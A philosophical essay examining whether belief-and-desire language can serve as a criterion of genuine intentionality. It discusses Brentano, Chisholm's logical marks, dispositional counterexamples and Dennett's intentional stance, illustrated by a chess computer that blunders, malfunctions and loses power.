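# Why belief-and-desire language cannot serve as a criterion of genuine intentionality

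## Intentionality and what a criterion for it would have to do

People say that a chess computer wants to win, or that it thinks its queen is in danger. When it crashes in the middle of a game, they stop talking this way and look for a loose cable. This change of language might show that the computer had beliefs and desires and lost them, or that it never had any, or it might show nothing about the computer.

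Philosophers treat the question as one about intentionality, which Dennett and Haugeland explain as "aboutness" in *Intentionality* (1987). A belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything.

### Brentano's thesis

The modern discussion of intentionality starts with the German philosopher Franz Brentano. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), he wanted to distinguish the subject matter of psychology from that of the physical sciences. He noticed that judging, loving and desiring always have an object, and he thought that no physical phenomenon has an object in this way. Textbooks summarize this idea as Brentano's thesis, which holds that all mental phenomena, and only mental phenomena, have intentionality. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano*, intentionality was one of six marks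 he gave for mental phenomena, another being that they seem to have no extension in space.

Aboutness is odd because a belief or desire can be about something that does not exist, whereas nobody can sit on a chair that does not exist. People once believed in Poseidon. Although there is no Poseidon, their belief was about him and not about Santa Claus, who does not exist either. Nor was it about the idea of Poseidon, since an atheist can agree that the idea exists without sharing the belief. Similarly, someone may want to own a two-ton diamond even if no such diamond has ever existed or ever will. They want a diamond and not the idea of one, which, as Dennett and Haugeland remark, they already have.

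Brentano came to this puzzle late, in remarks published in 1911, where he pointed out that a thinker must exist but the thing thought of need not. In 1874 he had used the phrase "intentional inexistence" for the way a mental act has its object. Crane argues in *Brentano on intentionality* that the phrase then meant only that the object exists *in* the mental act, though many readers have taken it to mean that the object may fail to exist.

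Critics have attacked both halves of the thesis that all and only mental phenomena have intentionality. They argue that some moods lack it, because a person can be depressed without being depressed about anything. They also argue that sentences, maps and portraits have it, because these are about things even though they are not minds. The usual answer to the second objection is that a map has only derived intentionality, which comes from the people who make and use it.

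The chess computer raises a more basic difficulty. Brentano offered intentionality as a way of telling the mental from the physical, but anyone who uses it that way must already be able to tell which things have intentionality. Grammar is little help here. Textor (2017), in *Brentano's Empiricism and the Philosophy of Intentionality*, points out that an infection is an infection *of* the ear and that in digestion something is digested, though neither process is about anything in the relevant sense. On Textor's reading, Brentano was advising his readers to recall their own acts of seeing, judging and wanting and to notice what these have in common, rather than defining the mental in terms they could grasp beforehand. This advice may help someone understand what intentionality is, but it can't help them decide whether a chess computer has any, because people can recall only their own mental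 acts.

### Intention and intensionality

"Intentionality" comes from a Latin verb for aiming or pointing and is only loosely connected with intending to do something, though the two are easily confused. An intention to castle on the next move has intentionality, but so do states that are not plans to do anything, such as the belief that the rook is pinned, regret about the opening and fear of losing on time. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, capitalised "Intentional" to keep the two meanings apart.

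"Intensionality", with an *s*, is a feature of sentences. A sentence is intensional if replacing a name in it with another name for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. Dennett and Haugeland use the example of a man called Jones who, unknown to his neighbours, is the Mad Strangler. If a woman is sitting next to Jones, she is sitting next to the Mad Strangler, whatever she thinks, so the sentence about where she sits is not intensional. But she can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless, so the sentence about her belief is intensional.

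Intentionality and intensionality are different notions, though they are connected. Reports of beliefs are usually intensional, and in the 1950s the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm built tests for the mental on that fact. But intentionality, in Brentano's sense, belongs to the woman's belief, while intensionality belongs to the sentence in which somebody reports it. Crane complains that analytic philosophers spent decades reading Brentano as if he had made a claim about verbs, when his claim was about phenomena. Dennett shares this habit. In 1971 he treats Intentionality as a feature of idioms and then draws conclusions about the systems that people describe in those idioms, an inference that needs scrutiny.

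### How beliefs and desires explain an action

A belief has a content, which a speaker can usually state in a clause beginning with "that", as in "the belief that the bridge is closed". Different attitudes can have the same content. For example, three people on a platform may respectively believe, hope and fear that the train is late. According to *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), the first person's attitude is a belief because that person regards the content as true.

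Desires also have content, but they relate to the world differently from beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper carries a list through a store, and a detective follows, writing down whatever goes into the basket. The two lists may match word for word. But if butter is on a list and margarine is in the basket instead, the mistake is in the shopping if the list is the shopper's, and in the list if it is the detective's. Beliefs are like the detective's list and should be corrected when false, while desires are like the shopper's, and a person with an unsatisfied desire has reason to change the world instead.

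Explaining an action normally requires both a belief and a desire. The American philosopher Donald Davidson called a pair that makes sense of an action a "primary reason". Dennett gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. An observer assumes the mouse believes that the cat is on the left and the cheese is on the right, and that it wants to eat the cheese and avoid the cat. The observer then predicts that it will go right. This prediction also assumes that the mouse is rational, meaning that it will do what is appropriate given what it believes and wants. Without that assumption, the beliefs and desires would be compatible with the mouse walking straight up to the cat.

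So no single piece of behaviour reveals a belief on its own. In another of Dennett's examples, a man standing under a tree shows that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry. If he is waiting for a friend, an onlooker cannot infer from his position what he believes about the weather. An observer who is free to adjust the desire can keep almost any hypothesis about the belief, and vice versa.

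This freedom to choose which belief and desire to attribute is harmless with people, because their wants are mostly familiar. It is a problem with unfamiliar systems, because some combination of belief and desire will fit nearly anything that moves. We could say that a river wants to reach the sea and believes that the way there is downhill. That fits the river's course well enough, but nobody concludes from it that rivers have beliefs and desires.

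### The words, their usefulness and the state

Three questions about the chess computer are easy to confuse: whether people describe it in terms of beliefs and desires, whether doing so helps them predict or explain its moves, and whether it is in any state that is really about the board or really a desire to win.

The fact that we can describe something in belief-and-desire language does little to settle whether it has genuine intentionality. A driver who says that the car hates cold mornings uses the language of desire, but someone who knew only that the engine starts badly in the cold could predict just as much.

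The chess computer is a better case because belief-and-desire language helps people predict its moves. Dennett observed in 1971 that the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict by following the program, let alone the physics. An opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the rules and the aim of checkmate, and expect the computer to make it. Dennett called this method of prediction the Intentional stance, and he called anything that people can at least sometimes predict and explain with it an Intentional system.

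Dennett's definition of an intentional system does not require that the system really have beliefs and desires. Whether an opponent calls the things ascribed to the machine "beliefs", "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots", the calculation and the predicted move are the same. Dennett used this point to set aside the question of whether the machine really believes anything. It also means that a correct prediction cannot show which label is right, since the prediction is the same under each.

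Another reason to distinguish usefulness from the state of the system is that usefulness varies with the person doing the predicting. Dennett says that something counts as an Intentional system only relative to an observer's way of predicting and explaining its behavior. He also allows that predicting the computer's next move from physics alone, though hopeless in practice, would work in principle. For a predictor who could do this, talk of what the machine wants would add nothing to the forecast, even though the machine's state would be unchanged. Dennett also describes psychiatric patients who are so unpredictable that the staff stop reasoning from beliefs and desires and manage them by their known patterns of response, yet it would be strange to conclude that these patients have no beliefs.

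Philosophers disagree about what the state itself would consist in. Many think that to have a belief is to have an internal representation with the right content. Interpretivists hold that to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour can be explained well by ascribing beliefs to it, so they would deny that any further fact accounts for the success of the description. They may be right, but this is a substantive theory of what beliefs are and needs an argument. The usefulness of ascribing beliefs to a system does not by itself show that the system has them.

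### What a criterion has to deliver

A criterion of intentionality would be a test that all and only genuine cases pass, and that an investigator can apply without already knowing which cases are genuine.

The test must give no false positives. If the river passes, the test is too weak, even if every person and mouse passes too. It must also give no false negatives. A test that required a system to state its beliefs in words would exclude the river, but it would also exclude the mouse and the newborn child before anyone had investigated whether they believe anything.

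The requirement of independence is easier to overlook. Suppose someone proposes that a system has intentionality if and only if sentences about its beliefs are *literally* true of it. This test would never misclassify anything, but it is useless, because we can't tell whether "the computer believes its queen is in danger" is literally true or a figure of speech without finding out whether the computer has beliefs. Adding a word like "literally", "really" or "genuinely" is a tempting way to fix an inaccurate test, but each such fix makes the test accurate by giving up its independence.

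Fallible evidence has to meet a much lower standard than a criterion. A fever is evidence of infection even though heatstroke also causes fever and some infections do not. So a person who denies that belief-and-desire language is a criterion can still hold that its success counts for something. But it is hard to say how much. Doctors know roughly how often fever misleads them because they can check for infection by other means, such as a blood culture. There is no agreed second method of checking for intentionality, so no one can work out how often the evidence is misleading.

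A criterion also differs from a definition, which specifies what it is for something to be of a certain kind. In a stock example repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all creatures with a heart also have a kidney, and vice versa. If that is so, having a kidney is a perfect criterion for having a heart, though it is no part of what a heart is. Conversely, "intentionality is aboutness" may be an adequate definition, but it does not help anyone sort chess computers from mice. This distinction somewhat helps a defender of a linguistic criterion, because the proposal that certain sentences pick out the mental does not require minds to consist of sentences, only that the sentences and the mental correspond without exception.

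A criterion of intentionality is worth looking for because people who disagree over whether a machine believes anything have no shared theory or instruments to settle the question. The linguist Noam Chomsky has remarked that nobody seeks the true criterion of the electrical or the mark of the chemical, and that the mental should be no different. The comparison is fair up to a point, and a good enough theory of minds might well make a criterion unnecessary. But physicists who disagree over whether something carries a charge already have the theory and instruments to find out.

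Whether a thing has genuine intentionality also matters morally, because many accounts of who can be wronged depend on beliefs, desires and interests. To lie to someone is to try to give them a false belief, so a thing that cannot have beliefs cannot be deceived. If harming someone means frustrating their desires or setting back their interests, a thing with neither cannot be harmed. Other accounts rest on the capacity to suffer, so intentionality would not decide every case. Dennett wrote that a person may treat a chess computer as a rational opponent at one moment and as a piece of hardware at the next without any inhumanity. Hardly anyone would object to that, but few would accept the same switch with a human opponent who faints at the board.

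## The logic of belief sentences as a test for the mental

The best-known attempt at a criterion of intentionality starts from the sentences people use about minds. In *Perceiving* (1957), Chisholm restated Brentano's contrast between mental and physical phenomena as a contrast between the kinds of sentence we need to describe them. This approach is attractive because a logician can work out what a sentence implies without a theory of minds, so people might be able to apply a test based on implications without first agreeing which things have beliefs.

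### Chisholm's three marks

Chisholm described three marks, and he called a sentence "intentional" if it has at least one of them.

One mark concerns existence. A simple declarative sentence has this mark if it contains a name or description, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that anything fits that name or description, or that nothing does. Chisholm's example is "Diogenes looked for an honest man". Neither this sentence nor its denial implies that there were honest men, or that there were none. "Diogenes sits in his tub" lacks the mark because it implies that there is a tub.

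Another mark applies to sentences that contain a statement as a clause. Such a sentence has the mark if neither it nor its denial implies that the clause is true or that it is false. "James believes there are tigers in ..." qualifies, since India may or may not have tigers whatever James believes. "He is able to visit India" does not imply that he will go, but its denial implies that he won't, so Chisholm did not count it as intentional.

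The remaining mark is the failure of substitution that makes a sentence intensional. Suppose sentence A contains a name or description, sentence E states that this name or description designates the same thing as another one, and sentence B is A with the second put in place of the first. A has the mark if A and E together do not imply B. Chisholm gave the example that most people knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was the one in command (A). Eisenhower was also the man who would follow Truman as president (E), but people did not yet know that the man who would follow Truman was the one in command (B).

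Chisholm needed the substitution mark for verbs such as "know" and "see". Nobody can know something false, so "We knew that Eisenhower was in command" implies that he was, and the sentence lacks the truth mark. Niel (2020) objects in *Intentionality and the Logico-Linguistic Commitment* that the substitution mark is an artificial addition. It comes from Gottlob Frege's theory of how words refer, and Niel sees no reason to connect it with the aboutness of minds except that it makes the criterion cover verbs such as "know". Niel is right about the history, but a criterion need not resemble what it picks out. It only has to apply to everything mental and nothing else.

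In his restated thesis, Chisholm claims that we do not need intentional sentences to describe nonpsychological phenomena. To describe believing, wanting, perceiving and other such attitudes, he claims, we must use either intentional sentences or terms that we do not need for nonpsychological phenomena. He added the second option because it is easy to invent a vocabulary that avoids the marks of intentional sentences. Instead of saying that a man takes something to be a deer, a psychologist could say that the man's "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive". That sentence has none of the marks, but we do not need the term "deer-inclusive" to describe nonpsychological phenomena such as rocks or weather.

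### The cash register

Both halves of the thesis are about what we need to say, not what we do say. Chisholm knew that people use intentional sentences about mindless things, and one of his own examples is "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12". Few people would add that the register knows that 7 and 5 are the number of months in a year, even though that number is also 12.

He replied that we can easily express the same thing by saying that if someone presses the key marked "7" and the key marked "5", the register will produce a slip marked "12". This version has none of the marks. If the key marked "7" is the key in the top left corner, then pressing the key in the top left corner and the key marked "5" will also produce that slip.

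It is less obvious why this paraphrase is good enough, since it does not mean the same as the original, at least if "knows" has its usual meaning. A child who knows that 7 and 5 are 12 can count out twelve apples or notice that a shopkeeper has given the wrong change, while the paraphrase describes only two keys and a slip. It also no longer refers to the number twelve, only to a slip with a mark that the customer reads as a number.

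The paraphrase probably leaves nothing out, because the register never knew anything, but anyone who relies on this reason has assumed the answer before applying the test.

A better answer comes from the exceptions to the paraphrase. The register produces no slip when it has run out of paper or a part has jammed, so the paraphrase is strictly false, but we can list such exceptions without mentioning anything the register believes or wants. Now suppose we paraphrase "Anna knows that 7 and 5 are 12" as "If you ask Anna what 7 and 5 make, she will say '12'". She won't say it if she mishears the question, suspects a trick, wants to annoy her teacher or thinks the teacher is asking someone else. We can't list these exceptions without talking about what Anna hears, suspects, wants and thinks, so the paraphrase has not got rid of the mental terms.

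Chisholm worked through a failure of this sort using expectation, which he thought was the most promising case for anyone hoping to define a mental state in other terms. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railroad station within twenty-five minutes. We might define this as Jones being in a bodily state that meeting her there in that time would fulfil, or that failing to meet her would disrupt. But Jones may meet his aunt and take her for someone else, or meet a stranger and take her for his aunt, so we have to add that he recognises her. Even then, finding her may surprise him because he believes the station is the bus terminal. So we have to add something about his beliefs. If he stays only briefly and does not care about his aunt, her absence may not disturb him. We can add that he looks for her, but "looks for" is the verb from the Diogenes example, and he may still find something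 at the station that he wants more than his aunt.

Chisholm found the same circle in attempts to define belief through speech. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had suggested, roughly, that a word's meaning for a speaker is the condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. If Karl, a German speaker, mistakes a fox for a dog and calls it a "Hund", then on Carnap's definition the fox meets the condition for being a "Hund". We could fix this by changing the definition to the condition that Karl must *believe* a thing meets, but meaning would then be defined in terms of belief, so we couldn't use it to explain what belief is.

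These failures do not prove that nobody will ever find a paraphrase, and Chisholm claimed only that his thesis was justified until someone did. He also conceded that we may be able to describe some simple expectations of infants and animals entirely in terms of reinforcement and frustration. The criterion would then group a dog that expects food when a bell rings with the cash register. Anyone who thinks that dogs really do expect things would have to call this a false negative.

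### Necessity and the number of planets

Paraphrase works less well against sentences about what must or might be so. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, retells an example that the American philosopher W. V. Quine gave when astronomers counted nine planets. Nine is necessarily greater than seven, and nine was the number of planets. But the number of planets was not necessarily greater than seven, since there could have been seven or fewer. So "Nine is necessarily greater than seven" has the substitution mark, although it is about arithmetic and not about anyone's mind.

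A defender might require all three marks at once, but *Linguistic Criteria of Intentionality* (Ciecierski, 2016) constructs a case that has them all. The case is the claim that it is contingent, meaning neither necessary nor impossible, that Socrates' fourth son was born in Sparta. Socrates had only three sons. Neither the claim nor its denial implies that a fourth existed, or that he was or wasn't born in Sparta. Swapping terms that refer to the same thing can also change whether a claim of contingency is true. It is contingent that the number of planets is eight, but it is not contingent that eight is eight.

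Chisholm's thesis is about which sentences we need, so he could reply that we can describe the physical world without talking about necessity. This is hard to believe, because the laws of physics seem to describe what must happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that statements of natural law also resist the substitution of terms that apply to the same things. Suppose it is a law that copper conducts electricity and that, by accident, the things that conduct electricity are exactly the things within some huge distance of the Earth. That would not make it a law that copper is within that distance.

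Chisholm's own paraphrases also depend on talk of unrealised possibilities. Alongside the cash register, he discussed the sentence "This weapon, suitably placed, is capable of causing the destruction of Boston". He replaced it with a conditional to the effect that Boston would be destroyed if the weapon were in a suitable place. By his rule, a compound sentence is intentional only if one of its component sentences is, so the conditional counts as non-intentional. But "would" in the conditional expresses much the same unrealised possibility as "is capable of" did in the original.

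The marks also miss some mental states. The French writer Romain Gary also used the name Ajar. Anyone who saw Gary saw Ajar, whether or not they knew that Gary was Ajar, and nobody could have seen him if he had not existed. "She saw Gary" therefore has none of the three marks, yet seeing a man seems to be directed at him just as thinking of him is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a defender can insist that such seeing is not an intentional state at all, but that is hard to accept for someone who, like Chisholm, wanted an account of perception.

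Chisholm's clause about special terms might handle the case of Gary, if "see" is a word we need only for creatures with minds. But that depends on whether cameras and motion detectors see anything. People who disagree about whether they do will also disagree about how to apply the clause.

### Brittle glass and thirsty acid

Martin and Pfeifer (1986), in *Intentionality and the non-psychological*, argued that the usual accounts of intentionality do not even separate it from the dispositions of lifeless objects. They called this "a quick road to panpsychism", the view that mind is present everywhere in nature. A disposition is a tendency or capacity to do something under certain conditions, such as the brittleness of glass. One of their examples is gold's solubility in aqua regia, a mixture of acids. Gold would be soluble in aqua regia even if nobody had ever mixed any, so this solubility,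 like Diogenes' search, involves something that need not exist.

Martin and Pfeifer considered five marks of intentionality: Chisholm's three, directedness towards an object, and a kind of vagueness that Anscombe had noticed in intentions. For example, someone who intends to put a book on a table need not intend to put it on any particular spot, though it must end up on one.

Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, thought some of the earlier examples were contrived, so he tried all five marks on the sentences "Joe wants to eat an apple" and "The pane of glass is liable to break". Both have the marks of existence, directedness and vagueness. Joe may never eat an apple, and the glass may never break. We can describe Joe's state only by mentioning the eating, and the glass's only by mentioning the breaking. Joe need not want an apple of any particular size, and the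 glass is not liable to break into any particular number of pieces. The truth mark fitted both sentences only after unnatural rewriting ("It is liable to be true that the pane of glass breaks"), and Place discarded it.

Chisholm's condition on denials gives his defenders a partial answer. If "liable to break" means "able to break", then denying the sentence implies that the glass won't break, and the sentence fails the test in the same way as the one about visiting India. Place accepted this point about inabilities in a later paper. But the answer does not work for "Gold is soluble in aqua regia", because neither that sentence nor its denial implies anything about whether aqua regia exists.

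The substitution mark did distinguish Joe from the glass. Even if the red apple on the left is the one Jane picked, Joe may want to eat the red apple on the left without wanting to eat the apple Jane picked. Place repeatedly tried and failed to find a parallel for the glass.

Martin and Pfeifer believed they had found a parallel in litmus paper. Suppose that an acid was able to turn a piece of litmus paper into the only pink object at a certain place, and that the only pink object there is also the only object there with a certain mass. It does not follow that the acid was able to turn the paper into the only object there with that mass. In *Vagueness as a mark of dispositional intentionality*, Place (1999) agreed that it doesn't follow but denied that this is a failure of substitution. He argued that when we describe what an acid can do, "the only pink object" stands for a range of possible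 results rather than the pink object that is actually there, so the two descriptions are no longer two ways of referring to one thing.

Place thought that the substitution mark is a sign of quotation, not the long-sought criterion of the mental. We normally describe a person's belief in words that the person would accept, so if we change the words we may misreport the belief. Substitution fails in the same way when we report speech. If Philip uttered the words "Tully denounced Catiline", he did not thereby utter the words "Cicero denounced Catiline", though Tully and Cicero were the same man. Place also used an observation of Davidson's about animals. Suppose Joe is pleased that Victor has returned, and Victor is the Bishop of Sodor and Man. If Joe is a man, he may not know that Victor is a bishop, so we can't conclude that he is pleased that the bishop has returned. If Joe is a dog, we can,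 because nobody would take "the bishop" to be Joe's way of putting it.

The dog example is not quite decisive, because a dog may greet its owner at the door and growl at the same man in a diving helmet, which suggests that animals also take one thing in different ways. But if Place is even roughly right, the substitution mark depends on whether a creature can talk, so a dog's pleasure lacks it, as does the brittleness of the glass.

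Because some marks fit both Joe and the glass, Martin and Pfeifer concluded that philosophers had not yet captured what intentionality is, while Place concluded that Brentano had been wrong about which things have it. Place argued that "intentionality" is a technical term that means whatever the accepted criteria make it mean, and that intentionality is therefore the mark of the dispositional, whether mental or physical. Their disagreement makes little difference to the question of whether a chess computer has beliefs, because even if Place is right and the computer has intentionality, its power cable has it too.

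### Attempts to repair the test

Chisholm kept looking for a better definition for years. Ciecierski quotes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who attended Chisholm's seminars at Brown University in the early 1960s. Kim recalled that Chisholm presented a new definition of "intentional sentence" at every session and challenged the members to refute it, which they usually could.

His last proposal dealt with prefixes, such as "John believes that" or "It is necessary that", which turn one sentence into a longer one. He suggested that a prefix is psychological if adding it to a sentence always gives a contingent sentence. This excludes "It is necessary that", because "It is necessary that 2 and 2 are 4" could not have been false. "John believes that" seems to pass, at least if John can believe contradictions. But "John knows that 2 and 2 are 5" could not be true, since nobody can know a falsehood.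 The proposal therefore wrongly excludes knowledge.

In the late 1960s Ausonio Marras and Dennett suggested a way to make Chisholm's test cover sentences about knowledge. They counted a sentence as intentional if it implies a sentence that has Chisholm's marks, as "John knows that it is raining" implies "John believes that it is raining". This brings in the sentences the test had missed, but it still wrongly counts sentences about necessity as intentional, because it uses the same marks to identify the implied sentences.

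Bealer, in *Materialism and the Logical Structure of Intentionality*, tried to rescue a purely logical account by looking at relations instead of sentences. Believing is a contingent relation to a proposition, and a person can stand in it whether or not the proposition is true. A person can also believe one proposition without believing another that is necessarily equivalent to it. For example, someone can believe that they have two shoes on without believing that the number of shoes they have on is the seventh root of 128, although that root is 2. Bealer took these features to be distinctive of the basic intentional relations. However, he saw that one can easily make up an artificial relation that has all these features but nothing to do with minds, so he limited the account to "natural" relations and left further theory to settle which relations those are. That may be a reasonable way to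 analyse intentionality, but people who disagree over whether a machine believes anything will also disagree over whether it stands in the natural relation of believing.

Some philosophers still thought a criterion was possible. Jacquette, in *Intentionality and Intensionality* (1986), acknowledged that counterexamples had defeated many proposals but still hoped for a criterion that does not try to reduce intentionality to something else. In the same year, Chisholm called his own attempt to view intentionality in this way "misguided". Ciecierski argues that defenders will probably have to define intentional sentences as those containing intentional verbs, and intentional verbs as those we use to talk about intentional states. An investigator would then need to know which states are intentional before applying the criterion.

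### From logical form to explanatory need

The counterexamples do not refute everything Chisholm said. Sanford, in *Chisholm on Brentano's thesis* (1997), distinguishes two claims. The first is that all psychological sentences, and no others, are intentional. The second is that no intentional sentence about the mind is equivalent to a nonintentional sentence, which Sanford finds more plausible and more interesting. Quine's planets and Place's pane of glass count against the claim that only psychological sentences are intentional, but they do not show that "Jones expects his aunt" can be restated in nonintentional terms. Morick, in *On the Indispensability of Intentionality* (1972), likewise called the search for a necessary and sufficient condition of the mental futile but still argued that intentionality is indispensable.

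This suggests a different test, which Chisholm was in effect already using on the cash register. We try to replace a description in terms of belief and desire with one that contains no such terms. If the replacement serves the same purpose, and we can state its exceptions without bringing the mental terms back, we did not need the original. The logical marks only help us check that the replacement contains no intentional language. The main task is to decide whether it serves the same purpose, and that depends on what the original was for. A shopkeeper who wants to know what the slip will say loses nothing by the paraphrase, but someone who wants to know why Jones is pacing on the platform loses the explanation if the paraphrase leaves out that he expects his aunt.

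The result of the test also depends on whether anyone has to be able to give the replacement. If a replacement only has to exist in principle, a complete physical description of Jones might count, and he would then fail the test along with the cash register. If someone has to be able to state and use it, the result will vary with who is describing the thing, just as the usefulness of belief-and-desire language does. Philosophers also disagree about what follows when no replacement is available. Chisholm thought that this supported Brentano. Quine agreed that intentional terms can't be explained without using other intentional terms, but concluded that they have no place in strict science.

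## The chess computer, at play and after a crash

A chess player trying to guess the computer's next move needs a different description of the machine from an engineer trying to find out why its screen has gone dark. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett described three methods of prediction, which he called stances, to suit such different purposes. Each stance rests on its own assumptions and fails when they are false.

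### The three stances

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature, as people do when they say that a branch will break under the coming snow. They don't need to know what the thing is for, so their method still works when the thing breaks down. They go wrong only if they have the facts or the laws wrong, or can't finish the calculation, as happens with a chess computer in the middle of a game. Dennett observed that people mostly save the physical stance for breakdowns, when one obvious condition, such as a loose plug or a case full of flood water, stops the machine from working.

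Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will work as designed and ignores what it is made of. A typist can predict that a typewriter's bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin without knowing anything about the bell. Dennett counted a computer's program as part of its design, so a person who has the program can predict a chess computer's next move by working through the instructions. They can do this at various levels of detail, down to the transistors and switches, but at every level they assume that each part works as designed. If a transistor burns out, the prediction fails, and they could not have foreseen this by studying the design. Dennett concluded that people can predict a malfunction only from the physical stance, except where a manufacturer has designed the product to fail after a certain time.

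An opponent who takes the intentional stance expects the computer to play the most rational move, which also assumes that the computer is well designed. By "rational" Dennett meant only that the machine is optimally designed for reaching its goals. A burnt-out transistor makes predictions from both the design stance and the intentional stance fail. Intentional-stance predictions also fail when a program runs perfectly but has a weakness. He called these predictions "very precarious" and credited programmers for how often they come true.

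People accept this risk because the other methods take too much work. Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful when there is reason to think that a thing is well designed and when predicting it in the other two ways is impractical. There is reason to think a chess computer is well designed because skilled people wrote its program. Dennett also imagined explorers on a distant planet who find creatures quite unlike any on Earth. If natural selection had shaped these creatures, the explorers could predict their behaviour by working out which goals and information would help the creatures survive, without assuming that they share any human tastes or feelings.

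### One position

Suppose the computer plays Black and the game opens 1.e4 e5 2.Bc4 Nc6 3.Qh5. White's queen on h5 and bishop on c4 both attack the pawn on f7, next to Black's king. If Black does nothing to stop it, the queen will take that pawn. This will be checkmate, because the king cannot take the queen while the bishop protects it and has no safe square.

Black has 28 legal moves, and 20 of them allow this checkmate. An opponent who takes the intentional stance reasons that the computer wants to avoid mate and has registered the threat, so it will choose one of the other eight. The opponent also assumes that it wants to keep its pieces and protect its king. Two of the eight moves put Black's queen where White's queen can capture it without loss, one exposes the king, and one gives away a pawn. Of the remaining four, the pawn move g6 blocks the white queen's path, Qe7 and Qf6 defend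 f7 with the black queen, and Nh6 defends it with a knight, though on a square where White's other bishop can soon attack it. So the opponent expects g6, Qe7 or Qf6.

This reasoning takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the program. It does not single out one move, and Dennett acknowledged that the goals and information people ascribe to a machine may not be enough to do so. Someone with the program and enough patience could predict the exact move. But narrowing 28 moves to three with so little effort is useful, and the opponent can check the prediction as soon as the computer moves.

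The prediction also depends on how good the opponent is at chess. Programs now beat the strongest human players, so a human will often fail to predict the machine's move in a complicated position. Even then, the intentional stance supports some safe predictions, such as that the machine will not allow a mate in one and that it will probably win.

The computer stores the positions of White's queen and bishop whatever it does next, but storing them is not enough for it to have "registered the threat". Dennett drew a comparison with a man who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he cannot read. In one sense the man possesses its information, but a computer must possess information in a different sense to use it in choosing a move. Dennett concluded that possessing information in this second sense is as much an intentional notion as belief. So replacing "the computer believes that White threatens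 mate" with "the computer has the information that White threatens mate" does not produce the kind of paraphrase that Chisholm gave for the cash register.

### From a blunder to a power cut

Now suppose that the same machine reaches this position several times in one day and that things go wrong in different ways.

In one game the computer is on its weakest setting, where the program looks at what its own move attacks and ignores White's reply. It plays Nf6, which attacks the white queen, and White mates on f7. White had predicted a different move. Dennett noted that when people's predictions about each other fail, they first revise what they took the other person to know or want, and only later doubt that the person is rational. White can do the same here and say that the computer wanted to win the queen and overlooked the threat of mate. If this revision didn't help White predict the next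 game, it would be no better than saying that the river believes the sea is downhill. It does help, because on this setting the computer will keep attacking pieces and missing replies.

In another game the program has a fault. When its calculation runs out of time, it should play the best move it has found so far, but because of a programming mistake it plays the first legal move on its list, which moves the a-pawn. Saying that the computer panics under time pressure would not lead an onlooker to expect the a-pawn to move rather than another piece whose move also allows mate. Someone who has read the program can predict the move exactly, though someone relying on the manual would get it wrong. The exact prediction is made from the design stance, even though the programmer never intended this behavior, because it is based on the instructions as written and every part is carrying them out.

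A worse fault might make the machine answer 3.Qh5 with f6, which is illegal because the f-pawn shields the king from the queen. Dennett imagines a similar case in people, a large group of poor players whose games contain on average three illegal moves that neither side notices. He denies that they are playing a different game that permits three illegal moves. He says that anyone who wants to predict what these players will do should talk about their tendencies to push pieces of wood around a board, not about chess moves. The same goes for a machine that plays f6, even though it is still running.

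Then the machine freezes. The opponent may not realise at first, because a computer working on a difficult position looks much the same. The program might be stuck in a loop, repeating the same few steps forever. Someone who had read the program carefully could then have predicted the freeze from the design stance, because no part has failed. If a chip has overheated instead, only facts about its physical state would have allowed someone to predict the freeze. So Dennett's claim that people can predict malfunctions only from the physical stance is true when a part fails, but not for every crash.

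Anyone who sees that the computer has lost power can tell that it will not make a move. The physical stance, which was hopeless during play, is now the easiest to use.

When the power returns, someone presses the switch and expects the machine to start up as designed. If it saved the game, the opponent can go back to predicting g6, Qe7 or Qf6. Otherwise, the opponent should expect a new game.

| Stage | What follows 3.Qh5 | Stance that yields the prediction |
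|---|---|---|
| Normal play | g6, Qe7 or Qf6 | Intentional |
| Blunder | Nf6, allowing mate | Intentional, if the opponent knows what the machine overlooks |
| Program fault | A move of the a-pawn | Design, working from the program as written |
| Freeze | No move | Design if the program is looping, physical if a part has failed |
| Power cut | No move | Physical |
| Restart with the game saved | g6, Qe7 or Qf6 | Design for starting up, then intentional |

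With the faulty program, the chess computer still produces moves, but taking the intentional stance and reasoning about what it wants no longer helps anyone predict them. So belief-and-desire language can stop being useful while the computer is still running.

### What Dennett did and did not say about breakdown

The claim that the computer is intentional while it plays and non-intentional when it crashes is an interpretation of Dennett's example. Dennett does not make this claim in his article, and parts of the article count against it.

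A machine counts as an intentional system only relative to someone's way of predicting it. In Dennett's account, the machine's opponent takes the intentional stance, its redesigner the design stance and its repairman the physical stance. Three people could take all three at once. A technician may be listening to the fan while the opponent worries about the attack on the queen's side. The technician's physical stance does not mean that the machine has crashed, or that the opponent is wrong to take the intentional stance.

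Under the definition, the intentional stance only has to work "at least sometimes". A computer that plays chess all morning and freezes at noon meets this condition, so it can still count as an intentional system after the crash. The definition does not specify whether past successes are enough for a machine that will never run again. But even if a ruined machine no longer counts as an intentional system, that does not mean it has lost any beliefs, since it never needed beliefs to count as one.

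The passage closest to the gloss is Dennett's remark that intentional explanation and prediction cannot accommodate breakdown or less than optimal design. He was writing about people who say they believe things that contradict each other. If we take such a person at his word, we have to ascribe an irrational set of beliefs to him, and if we insist that he is rational, we have to reject what he says about his own mind. Dennett thought that no coherent description in terms of beliefs fits this case. He was describing a limit of intentional explanation, and he did not infer that the person has stopped being an intentional system.

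On the same page he points out that we tolerate some poor performance in animals and chess computers. We can trick a mouse into a stupid belief and still explain its behavior by its beliefs. These two remarks can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because they concern different explanations. The false belief explains why the mouse runs the wrong way, but we may have to look to the design of its senses or brain to explain why it was so easy to fool.

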